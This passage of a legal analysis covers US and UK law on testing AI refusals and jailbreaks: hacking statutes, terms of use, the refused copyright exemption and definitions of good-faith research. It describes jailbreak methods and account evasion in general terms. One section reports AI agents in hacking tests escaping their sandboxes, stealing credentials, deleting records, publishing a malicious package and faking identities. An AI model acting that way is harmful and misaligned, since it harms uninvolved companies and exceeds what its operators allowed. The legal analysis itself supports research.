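The better argument is that *Van Buren* concerned areas of a computer, and a jailbreak doesn't take the tester into a new one. The tester uses the same account, model and text box as every other customer. The model wrote the exploit in response to the request, rather than retrieving it from a restricted file. Refusals also differ from ordinary access barriers, since a model may decline a request once and then answer the identical request on the next try. If a court still found the statute ambiguous, the rule of lenity would help the tester. Under that rule, courts resolve real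 doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

An ordinary refusal test on the tester's own account probably isn't an offense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though no court seems to have decided the point. The Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith research makes prosecution even less likely. A developer that sued would also have to prove a loss. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) includes the cost of investigating an intrusion among recoverable losses, so a developer might claim for its staff's time. But the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* tied "loss" to technological harm, such as corrupted files, and reading a model's answer doesn't corrupt anything.

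The legal risk grows if the tester obtains something already stored on the developer's systems, such as other customers' chats. Tricking the service into giving an ordinary account access to a model reserved for vetted users would also look a lot like bypassing an access restriction. A leaked system prompt is harder to classify because it is stored text that some developers keep secret and others publish.

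A tester who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids this issue because the only computer involved is their own.

### Opening a new account after a ban

The tester's legal position gets much worse if the developer closes the account and the tester opens another. The main precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit. This federal appeals court covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

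Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users gave it their Facebook passwords. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power Ventures got around the block and carried on. The court held that the company had no authorization after the letter, even though Facebook's own users had let it in (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The court also said that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself. By this standard, a tester who jailbreaks a model from a valid account only breaches the terms, but a developer that bans the tester has explicitly withdrawn its permission.

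A prosecutor could then argue that the tester had no right to use the service at all, and would no longer need to prove that a model's refusal is a barrier to access. Even harmless requests from the new account might be unauthorized. Using a false name or hiding the connection's origin would make the case more like Power Ventures.

The tester would have some defenses. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn had also told hiQ to stay away, but the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data was probably not access without authorization. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr reads *hiQ* and *Power Ventures* together to mean that the owner's limits matter if visitors have to log in, but not if the pages are open to everyone. Most AI services require a log-in, at least for their best models, so a banned tester looks more like Power Ventures than like hiQ.

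Kerr adds that courts have usually treated log-ins as gates because they protect something private, such as messages or a police database. Many websites now use accounts mostly to keep track of customers, and it isn't clear that these accounts create a private area in the same sense. An AI account stores private chats but also handles billing and usage limits. Banned testers who open new accounts of their own see only their own chats, which seems a decent defense, though relying on it would be risky.

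The form of the ban probably matters too. A letter telling a named person never to use the service again is much more explicit than an automated notice that one account has broken the rules. Appealing is the sensible response to either, but some of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues described had no chance to. Because a suspension can turn a breach of contract into a possible crime, a company's promise not to suspend good-faith testers has legal as well as practical value.

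### Amazon v. Perplexity and the agency test

A dispute about online shopping has since raised the question of who accesses a computer when an AI agent uses a website for someone. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't allow this, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a trial court issued a preliminary injunction barring the assistant from Amazon's website.

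The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built the product. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and the assistant was "a tool, not a person". Since Perplexity itself probably hadn't accessed anything, they did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal of permission counted.

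Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on August 18, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21, now relying on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

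The ruling helps companies that make AI tools more than the people who use them, because if the user is the one accessing a site, the user needs the authorization. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* argues that the decision shifts liability to users instead of removing it, and that websites' lawyers now know to threaten users. The judges did think it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize using such a browser to shop. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, concludes from the ruling that security researchers remain responsible for what their automated tools do and can't get around a lack of permission by having an agent visit the site.

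The judges limited their decision to the facts before them, which differ from how many AI agents work. Some agents contact outside websites from the developer's servers, so the party accessing the website might be the developer, the tester, or both. In an afterword to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman writes that a provider that does enough for its users will at some point become the legally responsible party, but that nobody can currently tell where that point is.

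Kerr had proposed deciding the case differently, using an agency test he first suggested in 2016 for shared passwords. Under this test, someone who uses another person's account has that person's authorization only while acting on their behalf. Kerr gives the example of asking his assistant to collect students' homework from his email account. While she does that, she has his permission and legally counts as him. If she used the password for her own purposes, she would be in the same position as someone who had guessed or stolen it.

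If a banned researcher borrows a colleague's account, Kerr's test would authorize an experiment run for the colleague (if the colleague may still use the service) but not one run for the researcher's own paper. That is more permissive than *Power Ventures*, where the account holders' consent didn't authorize access once Facebook had objected. The test would also authorize an AI agent to carry out a tester's instructions through the tester's own account. But the Ninth Circuit decided *Perplexity* without adopting the test, so a banned researcher still has to worry about *Power Ventures*.

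### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The basic offense in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is in some ways broader. A person commits it by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorized. The person need not succeed or do any damage, and the maximum sentence is two years. Access is unauthorized unless someone entitled to control it has consented to access "of the kind in question." A developer could argue that it had consented to ordinary requests but not to jailbreaks, and that a tester who had read the terms knew this. British courts have no settled equivalent of the gate test. In 1997 they cleared two police officers who, much like Van Buren, had obtained information from the police computer for private reasons, but two years later the House of Lords criticized the reasoning in that case. The law is therefore less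 reassuring for a British tester than *Van Buren* is for an American one. A proposed defense for researchers had stalled as of July 2026, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). The knowledge requirement should at least protect someone who honestly believed that a test was permitted.

### What a developer can do about a breach of contract

Contract law covers much more of what refusal testers do than anti-hacking law does. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited deliberately bypassing its restrictions to obtain harmful output, with jailbreaking as a named example, unless Anthropic had authorized it beforehand. Google's generative AI policy prohibited circumventing safety filters, though Google reserved the right to make exceptions for scientific and educational purposes. A tester who deliberately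 gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, without the company's permission, may well have broken such rules, even if the test was careful.

To claim a breach of its terms of use, a developer only has to show that the tester agreed to the terms and broke them, not that the tester got past an access restriction or meant any harm. The developer's easiest remedy is to close the account, which doesn't require going to court. It can also seek an injunction ordering the tester to stop, or damages for its losses. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that a company might claim unfair competition or trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's property.

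A tester who defeats a CFAA claim may still be liable for breaching terms of use. In *hiQ*, the company won its argument about public data in the appeals court, but the trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on the conduct. The figure is a poor guide to what an academic might owe, because hiQ was a business whose products relied on LinkedIn's data. A developer would struggle to show that it lost much money because a tester read a forbidden answer. But even a weak claim costs money to defend against, and an injunction can end a research project.

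In a footnote to its *Perplexity* decision, the Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has also used those terms against Meta's Muse assistant. In September 2026, people who sent Muse to shop at Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to as customers.

A safe harbor in the developer's terms would remove most of the contractual risk to researchers. If it also authorized the testing, it would remove most of their risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for accessing the developer's own servers. Bypassing digital locks raises a separate question under copyright law.

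### When the model reaches someone else's computer

A model with live tools can break into a real system during a test. This happened several times in 2026 to testers with far more money and expertise than most academics have.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three incidents that the company found by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. The report came out on July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

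All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and the model could get online. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models were running without the safeguard classifiers that protect Anthropic's public products, as is normal in tests of hacking ability.

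- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it broke into the real company, where it took log-in credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. It also deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database.
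- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had been misled about where they were. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Unlike Mythos 5, it attacked much less often when the researchers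 added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

That last result suggests an easy precaution, which is to state in the instructions exactly which machines the model may attack. But instructions aren't enough protection on their own. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5.

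A model can cause trouble even when testers give it internet access deliberately. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet for its own tests in July, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Policy Pulse* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a volunteer who maintains an open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

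In all of these cases, the developer wanted the testing done, but the companies and volunteers it affected had not agreed to it. Anthropic could authorize an attack on its own practice machines, but it could not consent for the security company whose scanner installed the package. An independent tester would face the same limit, even with a perfect safe harbor from Anthropic.

It's less clear whether accidents like these are crimes. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), suggests that a company might be liable under the part of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. The alert also cites Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction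 in 1991.

This theory is incomplete because the cited provision requires intentional access without authorization, even though recklessness is enough for the *damage*. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, whereas a tester who believes that a model is locked in a closed network doesn't intend it to enter anything outside. Techdirt reports a general view that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents probably didn't violate the CFAA, but warns that the companies shouldn't feel too safe. Alston & Bird found no criminal cases about autonomous hacking by AI agents as of July 30, so any prediction is partly guesswork.

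The excuse would be much weaker for a tester who deliberately connects an agent to the internet and gives it an open-ended goal, now that several developers have published accounts of what can go wrong. It would fail completely for a tester who has a jailbroken model attack a stranger's server to see whether the exploit works. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Owners may also be able to sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. The Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open in *Perplexity*.

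Independent testers usually work with models protected by classifiers, which the models in these incidents lacked. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported. But a tester looking for refusal failures is trying to defeat those classifiers, so a successful test may leave the tester without that protection.

The tester should therefore turn off the model's tools unless the test needs them. If the test does need them, the target should be a decoy on a network with no route to the internet, and the tester should confirm that no route exists before starting. Someone should also watch the logs while the model works. Anthropic listed better checks of this kind and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented its own incidents. Two of the affected organizations hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them.

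## The refused copyright exemption and the evidence that legal risk deters research

An ordinary refusal test probably doesn't break US anti-hacking law, but copyright law separately bans bypassing digital locks, and a jailbreak somewhat resembles that. In 2024, researchers asked the US government to exempt AI testing from the ban. Officials refused, mostly because they thought the ban didn't cover the testing. They also found no good evidence that the ban had stopped anyone's research, which raises the question of how much legal risk deters researchers.

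### The ban on breaking digital locks

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, partly because people could make and spread near-perfect copies of films, music and software on a huge scale. Its Section 1201 makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure meets that definition if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or bypassing, removing or disabling the measure, without that authority.

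Section 1201 prohibits breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Copyright also protects software, so someone who breaks a lock just to study a program can violate section 1201 without pirating anything. The copyright owner can sue, and willful violations for profit can be crimes.

Congress wrote some permanent exceptions into the act, including one for security testing, and set up a process for adding temporary ones. Every three years, anyone may ask the US Copyright Office for an exemption. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy. The Register then makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended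 more than two dozen, including ones for captioning films for disabled students and repairing restaurant equipment. One of the renewed exemptions covers good-faith security research.

The people who ask for an exemption have to prove that they need it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out four things that they must show to be more likely than not:

- Copyright protects at least some of the works in question.
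- The use they have in mind is legal under copyright law. An arguable case isn't enough.
- Section 1201 is causing their difficulty, rather than a contract, a market trend or something else.
- The difficulty is real and substantial, or probably will be within three years. Mere inconvenience and isolated cases don't count.

An exemption only lets researchers bypass access controls. It doesn't let anyone sell tools for doing so, and it is no defense to claims under the CFAA or for breach of contract.

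### Who wanted an AI exemption

The request, which the office labeled Class 4, began with a short petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted to let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, two policy groups (the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy) and a group of academics that included Klyman and Longpre asked for a much broader exemption. The final request covered "good-faith AI trustworthiness research", meaning tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement or harmful outputs, in a setting designed to avoid harm.

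The proposed exemption would have covered tests of hacking requests. One study in the evidence tried jailbreaks in thirteen forbidden areas, including malware generation. The Register noted that the researchers' techniques hardly varied with the topic, so her conclusions should apply to a jailbreak for malware as much as to one for hate speech.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research. The opponents were an app makers' trade group, the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of the film, music, news and video game industries. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name.

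The disc licensors feared that the exemption would let people break the copy protection on any Blu-ray player that contained some AI. The supporters' proposed wording did reach that far, since it covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates". The opponents also argued, more convincingly, that the supporters hadn't identified a lock or explained how they would break it, and that the real obstacle was the developers' terms of use.

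In a 2024 letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, NTIA conditionally supported the exemption. It doubted that section 1201 covered several of the techniques the researchers were worried about, so it asked the Register to say so plainly if she agreed, and to recommend the exemption if she thought the law did apply.

### Why the Register refused

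The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption on October 18, 2024, and the Library of Congress issued the final rule ten days later. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably legal under copyright law. She considered only generative AI services that developers run on their own servers, because all of the supporters' difficulties seemed to come from those. She concluded, for two reasons, that the supporters had not shown that the law caused these difficulties.

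One reason for the refusal was that the developer controls the service. It can close accounts, restrict purchases or change a model in the middle of a study, and it could do so even if section 1201 didn't exist. Perlmutter quoted Longpre and colleagues' own statement that a legal safe harbor wouldn't prevent suspensions. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official named Wilson said that an exemption wouldn't have solved the problems in the petition, and that other agencies or Congress might want to act.

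The other reason was that the researchers probably weren't circumventing anything. Perlmutter went through their techniques in some detail.

| What the tester does | Does it circumvent an access control? | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the terms of use from a valid account | No | The tester logged in with valid credentials |
| Opens a new account after a ban | No | The new credentials are also valid |
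| Slows down automated requests to stay under a usage limit | Probably not | This obeys the limit |
| Switches internet addresses to avoid a usage limit | Probably not | The limit doesn't control access to a work, though she had little evidence |
| Uses a jailbreak prompt | Probably not | The system processes it like any other prompt |
| Fine-tunes a model so that its refusals weaken | Probably not | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken them too |

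On accounts, she relied on rulings by most federal trial courts that using a valid password isn't circumvention, even without permission. She specifically mentions new accounts in her conclusion, but the same reasoning seems to cover using a colleague's account.

On jailbreaks, Perlmutter divided a service's safeguards into outside filters, hidden instructions to the model, and training. She concluded that none of them effectively controls access, because users don't have to supply anything special to get an answer and can use a nearly infinite variety of prompts. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a filter, but it doesn't remove, disable or damage the filter. A developer that punishes a tester does so under its own reading of its terms. She thought the technique closest to traditional circumvention was adding a string of seemingly random text to a prompt that the model would otherwise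 refuse, but even this might not bypass the model's training any more than clever wording does.

This reasoning still holds up fairly well, even though filters have improved. Perlmutter cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content even when no one was trying to evade them, and the best classifiers of 2026 are far better. Her argument doesn't depend much on how often a filter fails, because even a very strict one lets anyone with an account send harmless prompts and get answers.

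Perlmutter described log-in checks as a "paradigmatic" access control and warned that hacking one could violate section 1201. A tester who tricks GPT-5.5 into writing an exploit therefore faces much less risk under that section than one who breaks into the account system to reach GPT-5.5-Cyber, which its developer reserves for vetted users.

### What remained uncertain

Nobody had settled whether copyright protects AI models. Even if it does, someone who types into a chatbot may not access the model in the legal sense, because other programs relay the messages. Perlmutter left both questions open because the request failed regardless.

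Perlmutter and NTIA disagreed about system prompts. Copyright might protect the text of a system prompt, and developers sometimes train a model not to reveal it. NTIA's view was that a tester who uses a jailbreak to extract that text has circumvented an access control. Perlmutter replied briefly that jailbreak prompting, as the evidence described it, was unlikely to count as circumvention. NTIA's argument seems stronger for system prompts than for ordinary refusals, because the tester obtains an existing text that somebody was trying to protect. Someone testing hacking refusals can usually avoid the issue by not trying to extract the system prompt.

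Her analysis also excluded AI that is built into devices, as well as models that researchers run on their own machines. The supporters hadn't shown any problems in either case. A tester who removes the refusals from an open-weight model could still use her argument that training isn't an access control, but she didn't formally decide the point.

As a fallback, NTIA had suggested reading the existing exemption for security research to cover some AI testing. The Justice Department thought that exemption already covered many kinds of research into the security of AI models, though perhaps not research into bias. Perlmutter declined to reinterpret it, partly because nobody had properly asked to expand it. She also noted that it applies only to devices that researchers have lawfully acquired, or to systems whose owner or operator has authorized the work. Someone who tests a hosted model without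 permission would therefore not qualify, however broadly officials read "security".

### How a refusal can lower legal risk

The Copyright Office refused the exemption but gave researchers something they had asked for, a statement that these safeguards aren't access controls. The Hacking Policy Council had requested that statement if the office took that view. NTIA had pressed for it too, warning that if opening a new account after a ban counted as circumvention, users of any online service could break federal law by signing up again after a suspension. Perlmutter also thought that granting the exemption might do harm by implying that everyone outside it was breaking the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described the decision favorably in the title *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

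A tester who gets a threatening letter about section 1201 can now quote the Register of Copyrights' reading of the law. In some ways that reading is more favorable to testers than an exemption would have been, because it doesn't expire after three years or depend on the tester's good faith or the topic of the research.

Perlmutter's conclusions still protect testers less than an exemption would. An exemption is a regulation, and a tester who met its conditions wouldn't need to argue about whether a filter counts as a digital lock. Her conclusions are one official's interpretation of the statute, which a judge may find persuasive but doesn't have to follow. She hedged most of them with words like "likely" and "on this record", so a developer could bring better evidence about how its safeguards work. The developer could also quote NTIA's letter against a tester who had extracted a system prompt.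 Perlmutter wrote in a footnote that she wasn't approving of the conduct.

A section 1201 claim over a jailbreak looks weak, and an exemption wouldn't have kept anyone's account open, so the difference has limited practical importance. The bigger danger is that testers will take the refusal to mean their work is legal. Opening a second account after a ban, for example, probably doesn't violate section 1201 but may well violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

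### The 2027 cycle

Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026, and four of them asked the Copyright Office to renew the exemption for security research. Specter (2026) wrote in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that security researchers still face legal threats and that the DMCA remains a concern. Michael Specter is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech who studies devices such as voting machines, smartphones and home routers. Blaze and Bellovin filed another of the four petitions.

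On October 28 the U.S. Copyright Office published a notice of proposed rulemaking. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition and will get a full review. The security research exemption should therefore last until October 2030. Renewal would help people who take apart routers, but it would do little for someone testing a hosted chatbot without the developer's permission.

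The office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Its page on the proceeding names only one, on software repair, so it is unclear from the page whether any of the ten concerns AI. Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. If none of the classes covers AI testing, researchers would ordinarily have to wait for the following cycle, whose exemptions would begin in late 2030.

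Supporters of an AI exemption would need better evidence than they had in 2024. Perlmutter said she didn't require proof of a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but nobody had given her an example of someone dropping a project because of section 1201. Supporters had relied on general statements, including Longpre and colleagues' open letter. NTIA found these statements convincing. It added that terms of use don't make section 1201 harmless, since breaching a contract may carry a much lower penalty than violating section 1201.

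Perlmutter had the stronger argument on the question of proof, because people can sincerely fear a law that isn't affecting what they do. But she also cited the many published jailbreak studies as a sign that research was going ahead, which is weak evidence because abandoned studies don't get published.

### What Park and Thomas heard from researchers

In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), Sunoo Park, a computer scientist and lawyer at New York University, and Daniel Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde, looked for the abandoned projects. The study was published at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. They interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom, and who described 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals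 who had together supported thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours, between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary on disclose.io's blog.

Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that legal risk led researchers to abandon projects, keep findings to themselves or avoid whole subjects. Many of the accounts are the kind Perlmutter had found missing, though they concern other fields. One researcher withdrew a conference talk: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on despite the risk, often because they saw the work as a public service.

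Some researchers found security flaws but did not report them for fear of the consequences. *Above the Parapets* calls this stockpiling. It leaves the flaws unfixed and makes the researchers targets for theft and bribery. According to the study, three participants were offered "life-changing money" for the flaws they had found and for their silence.

Participants named contract law as a risk far more often than any other. The CFAA came next, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Participants also said that the existing DMCA exemption for security research didn't always reassure them. They found legal threats costly and disruptive even when the claim was doubtful and the company never followed through. Sometimes a lawyer's reply ended the matter. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly happy with the result, while experiences with university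 lawyers were more negative than positive.

This is strong evidence that legal risk sometimes stops good research. It can't show how often, because Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced legal risk. Park's call for volunteers on disclose.io's forum, *Research on legal risk experiences*, invited anyone who had needed to think seriously about the subject, even if nothing came of it. Researchers who had never thought about the law had no reason to reply. The sample could also understate the problem, since people who quit the field years ago may not read the forum. Park and Thomas acknowledge these limits and warn that their data don't support quantitative comparisons.

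An older set of interviews suggests one way legal risk deters research. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, interviewed twenty security researchers, some of whom it found through earlier interviewees, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. According to the report, as quoted by Gizmodo, most of those who mentioned the DMCA were confident they could tell when their work might involve it, but few were confident about what it then allowed. If researchers hold back mainly because they don't know what the law allows, a clear official statement such as Perlmutter's could help without a change in the law. It probably wouldn't help everyone, since even a formal exemption hasn't fully reassured Park and Thomas's participants.

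### Suspensions and threats over AI testing

For AI, the documented cases are few and mostly involve lost accounts.

The case closest to refusal testing comes from *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks on popular chatbots that the Hacking Policy Council submitted as evidence. Baidu, the Chinese company behind the chatbot Ernie, suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. The researchers left Ernie out of their main experiments and ran only a small test on it, partly because of the suspensions and partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese. They tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and reported no trouble.

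In the other case, Gary Marcus and Reid Southen were examining whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney banned Southen twice after he first reported results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten "legal action" against users who try to violate other people's intellectual property. Perlmutter noted that the threat wasn't aimed specifically at Southen and that he had finished the work.

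Longpre and colleagues wrote that lost fees could quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. Perlmutter objected that they gave no source for this and didn't compare the cost with a normal research budget. She was right about the sourcing, but the fees matter less than losing an account that other projects depend on.

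The best evidence of deterrence in the 2024 proceeding may be an observation by Longpre and colleagues that Perlmutter quoted for a different purpose. They noted that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's open models, because researchers could run those on their own machines without anyone closing their accounts. If that is right, the threat of suspension redirected research more than it stopped it, moving it away from the services that most people were using. That is still a harm, although an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't have reduced it.

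The 2024 evidence contains no lawsuits or letters threatening to sue anyone for testing a model's refusals. The closest example comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI claimed that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. But OpenAI was defending itself against a well-funded opponent, not pursuing a researcher, and Perlmutter found no clear link between the accusation and section 1201.

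### Whether the software evidence applies to AI

Park and Thomas's interviews with security researchers are much more detailed than any evidence available about AI testers, and some of the findings probably apply to AI testers too. Contract law worried the participants most, and terms of use are also the main legal problem for people who test hosted models. A threatening letter would presumably frighten a machine learning student as much as it frightened the security researchers.

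AI testers probably face different risks from other security researchers. A security researcher can often buy a router and take it apart at home, so the manufacturer has to go to court to stop the work. An AI developer can stop a test by closing the tester's account, which makes lawsuits less likely and suspensions more damaging. Only a few companies run the most capable models, so a tester who loses access to one can't easily find a substitute.

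AI testers may also think about the law less. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that academics in security, platform auditing and adversarial machine learning (the study of how to fool AI systems) have kept working despite considerable legal barriers. Many don't consider legal risk at all, or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. The law can't deter people who never think about it, but it can still be used to punish them. For these researchers, a safe harbor would mainly offer protection if something went wrong, and might not lead to much more testing.

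Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Someone could interview AI testers who gave up on a project, and ask a broader sample of machine learning researchers whether they had ever avoided a model because of its terms. The developers have the most useful numbers, since they know how many accounts they have closed over jailbreak attempts and how many of the owners appealed by saying they were doing research.

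## How laws define good-faith research

Most laws and policies that protect security researchers cover only research done in good faith, but they define good faith differently. Protection depends on why someone did the research under a purpose test, how they did it under a conduct test, and whether it caused harm under an outcome test. Rules often combine these tests, and a researcher can pass one and fail another. The choice of test matters a lot for AI because researchers can use a careful method but can't fully control what a model does.

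### The US Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) relies mostly on purpose. It is part of the department's manual for federal prosecutors. Under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the person intended to do good-faith security research and actually did it. The definition has three parts:

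- The person accessed a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- They worked in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public.
- They used what they learned primarily to make that kind of device or online service, or its users, safer.

A careful tester whose experiment goes wrong can still qualify, because the testing only has to be "designed to avoid" harm. The word "solely" is much stricter. Read literally, it would exclude almost everyone, since a doctoral student also wants a thesis and a consultant also wants to be paid. The policy's only example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort their owners, which suggests that prosecutors wouldn't hold a salary or a publication against anyone.

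A refusal failure may not count as a security flaw. The department took its definition from the Register of Copyrights, who recommended it in 2021 for the exemption from the ban on breaking digital locks. The department later read that exemption as covering much AI security research, so someone who tests hacking refusals has a decent argument that the definition covers their work, and a better one than someone who studies bias.

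For most refusal tests, good faith should never come up, because the Department of Justice's policy also limits what prosecutors may treat as unauthorized access. They may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, and not just a contract, divides the computer into separate areas, such as folders or user accounts. The person must also have had no right to enter the area under any conditions. A jailbreak doesn't obviously take the tester into a new area. The policy also rules out cases based solely on breaking the terms of a web service that the public can join "without human intervention". An ordinary chatbot account fits that description, but access to a restricted model might not if an employee reviews each application.

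The policy helps testers less after a service bans them. If the service's owner has clearly withdrawn permission, for example in a cease-and-desist letter that the tester received and understood, the department treats any later access as unauthorized. A tester who then opened a new account would have to rely on the definition of good-faith research.

The Justice Department's policy is still in effect. Its text is still dated May 2022, and official guidance from July 2026 links to it. But prosecutors also consider whether a case involves a new kind of crime or a novel technique, and AI-assisted hacking involves both.

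The Justice Department's policy guides only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still use their own computer crime laws, and a company can still sue. The policy expressly creates no right that a defendant could enforce, so a researcher charged in spite of it couldn't get the case dismissed on that ground. The only checks on prosecutors under the policy are internal to the department. They must consult its computer crime section before bringing charges, and if that section advises against alleging that someone exceeded authorized access, they need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to do so. A future attorney general could withdraw the policy.

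### The five-agency guide

On July 15, 2026, five cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for software makers and online services. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was the lead US author. The guide includes a sample safe harbor for companies to adapt. Under it, a company promises to treat research as authorized, and not to pursue or recommend legal action over it, if the researcher makes "a good-faith effort to comply with this policy".

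This test is based on conduct and allows for honest mistakes. Suppose a company's policy limits automated requests, and a tester sets a script to stay under the limit, but a bug makes it send too many. The tester was trying to follow the rule, so the promise should still apply. The promise probably wouldn't protect someone who had never read the policy.

The company also promises to speak up for the researcher if a third party takes legal action, but only over activities "conducted in accordance with this policy". On a strict reading, the company couldn't sue the tester with the faulty script, but it wouldn't have to help if somebody else did. The sample covers only legal action, not account suspension.

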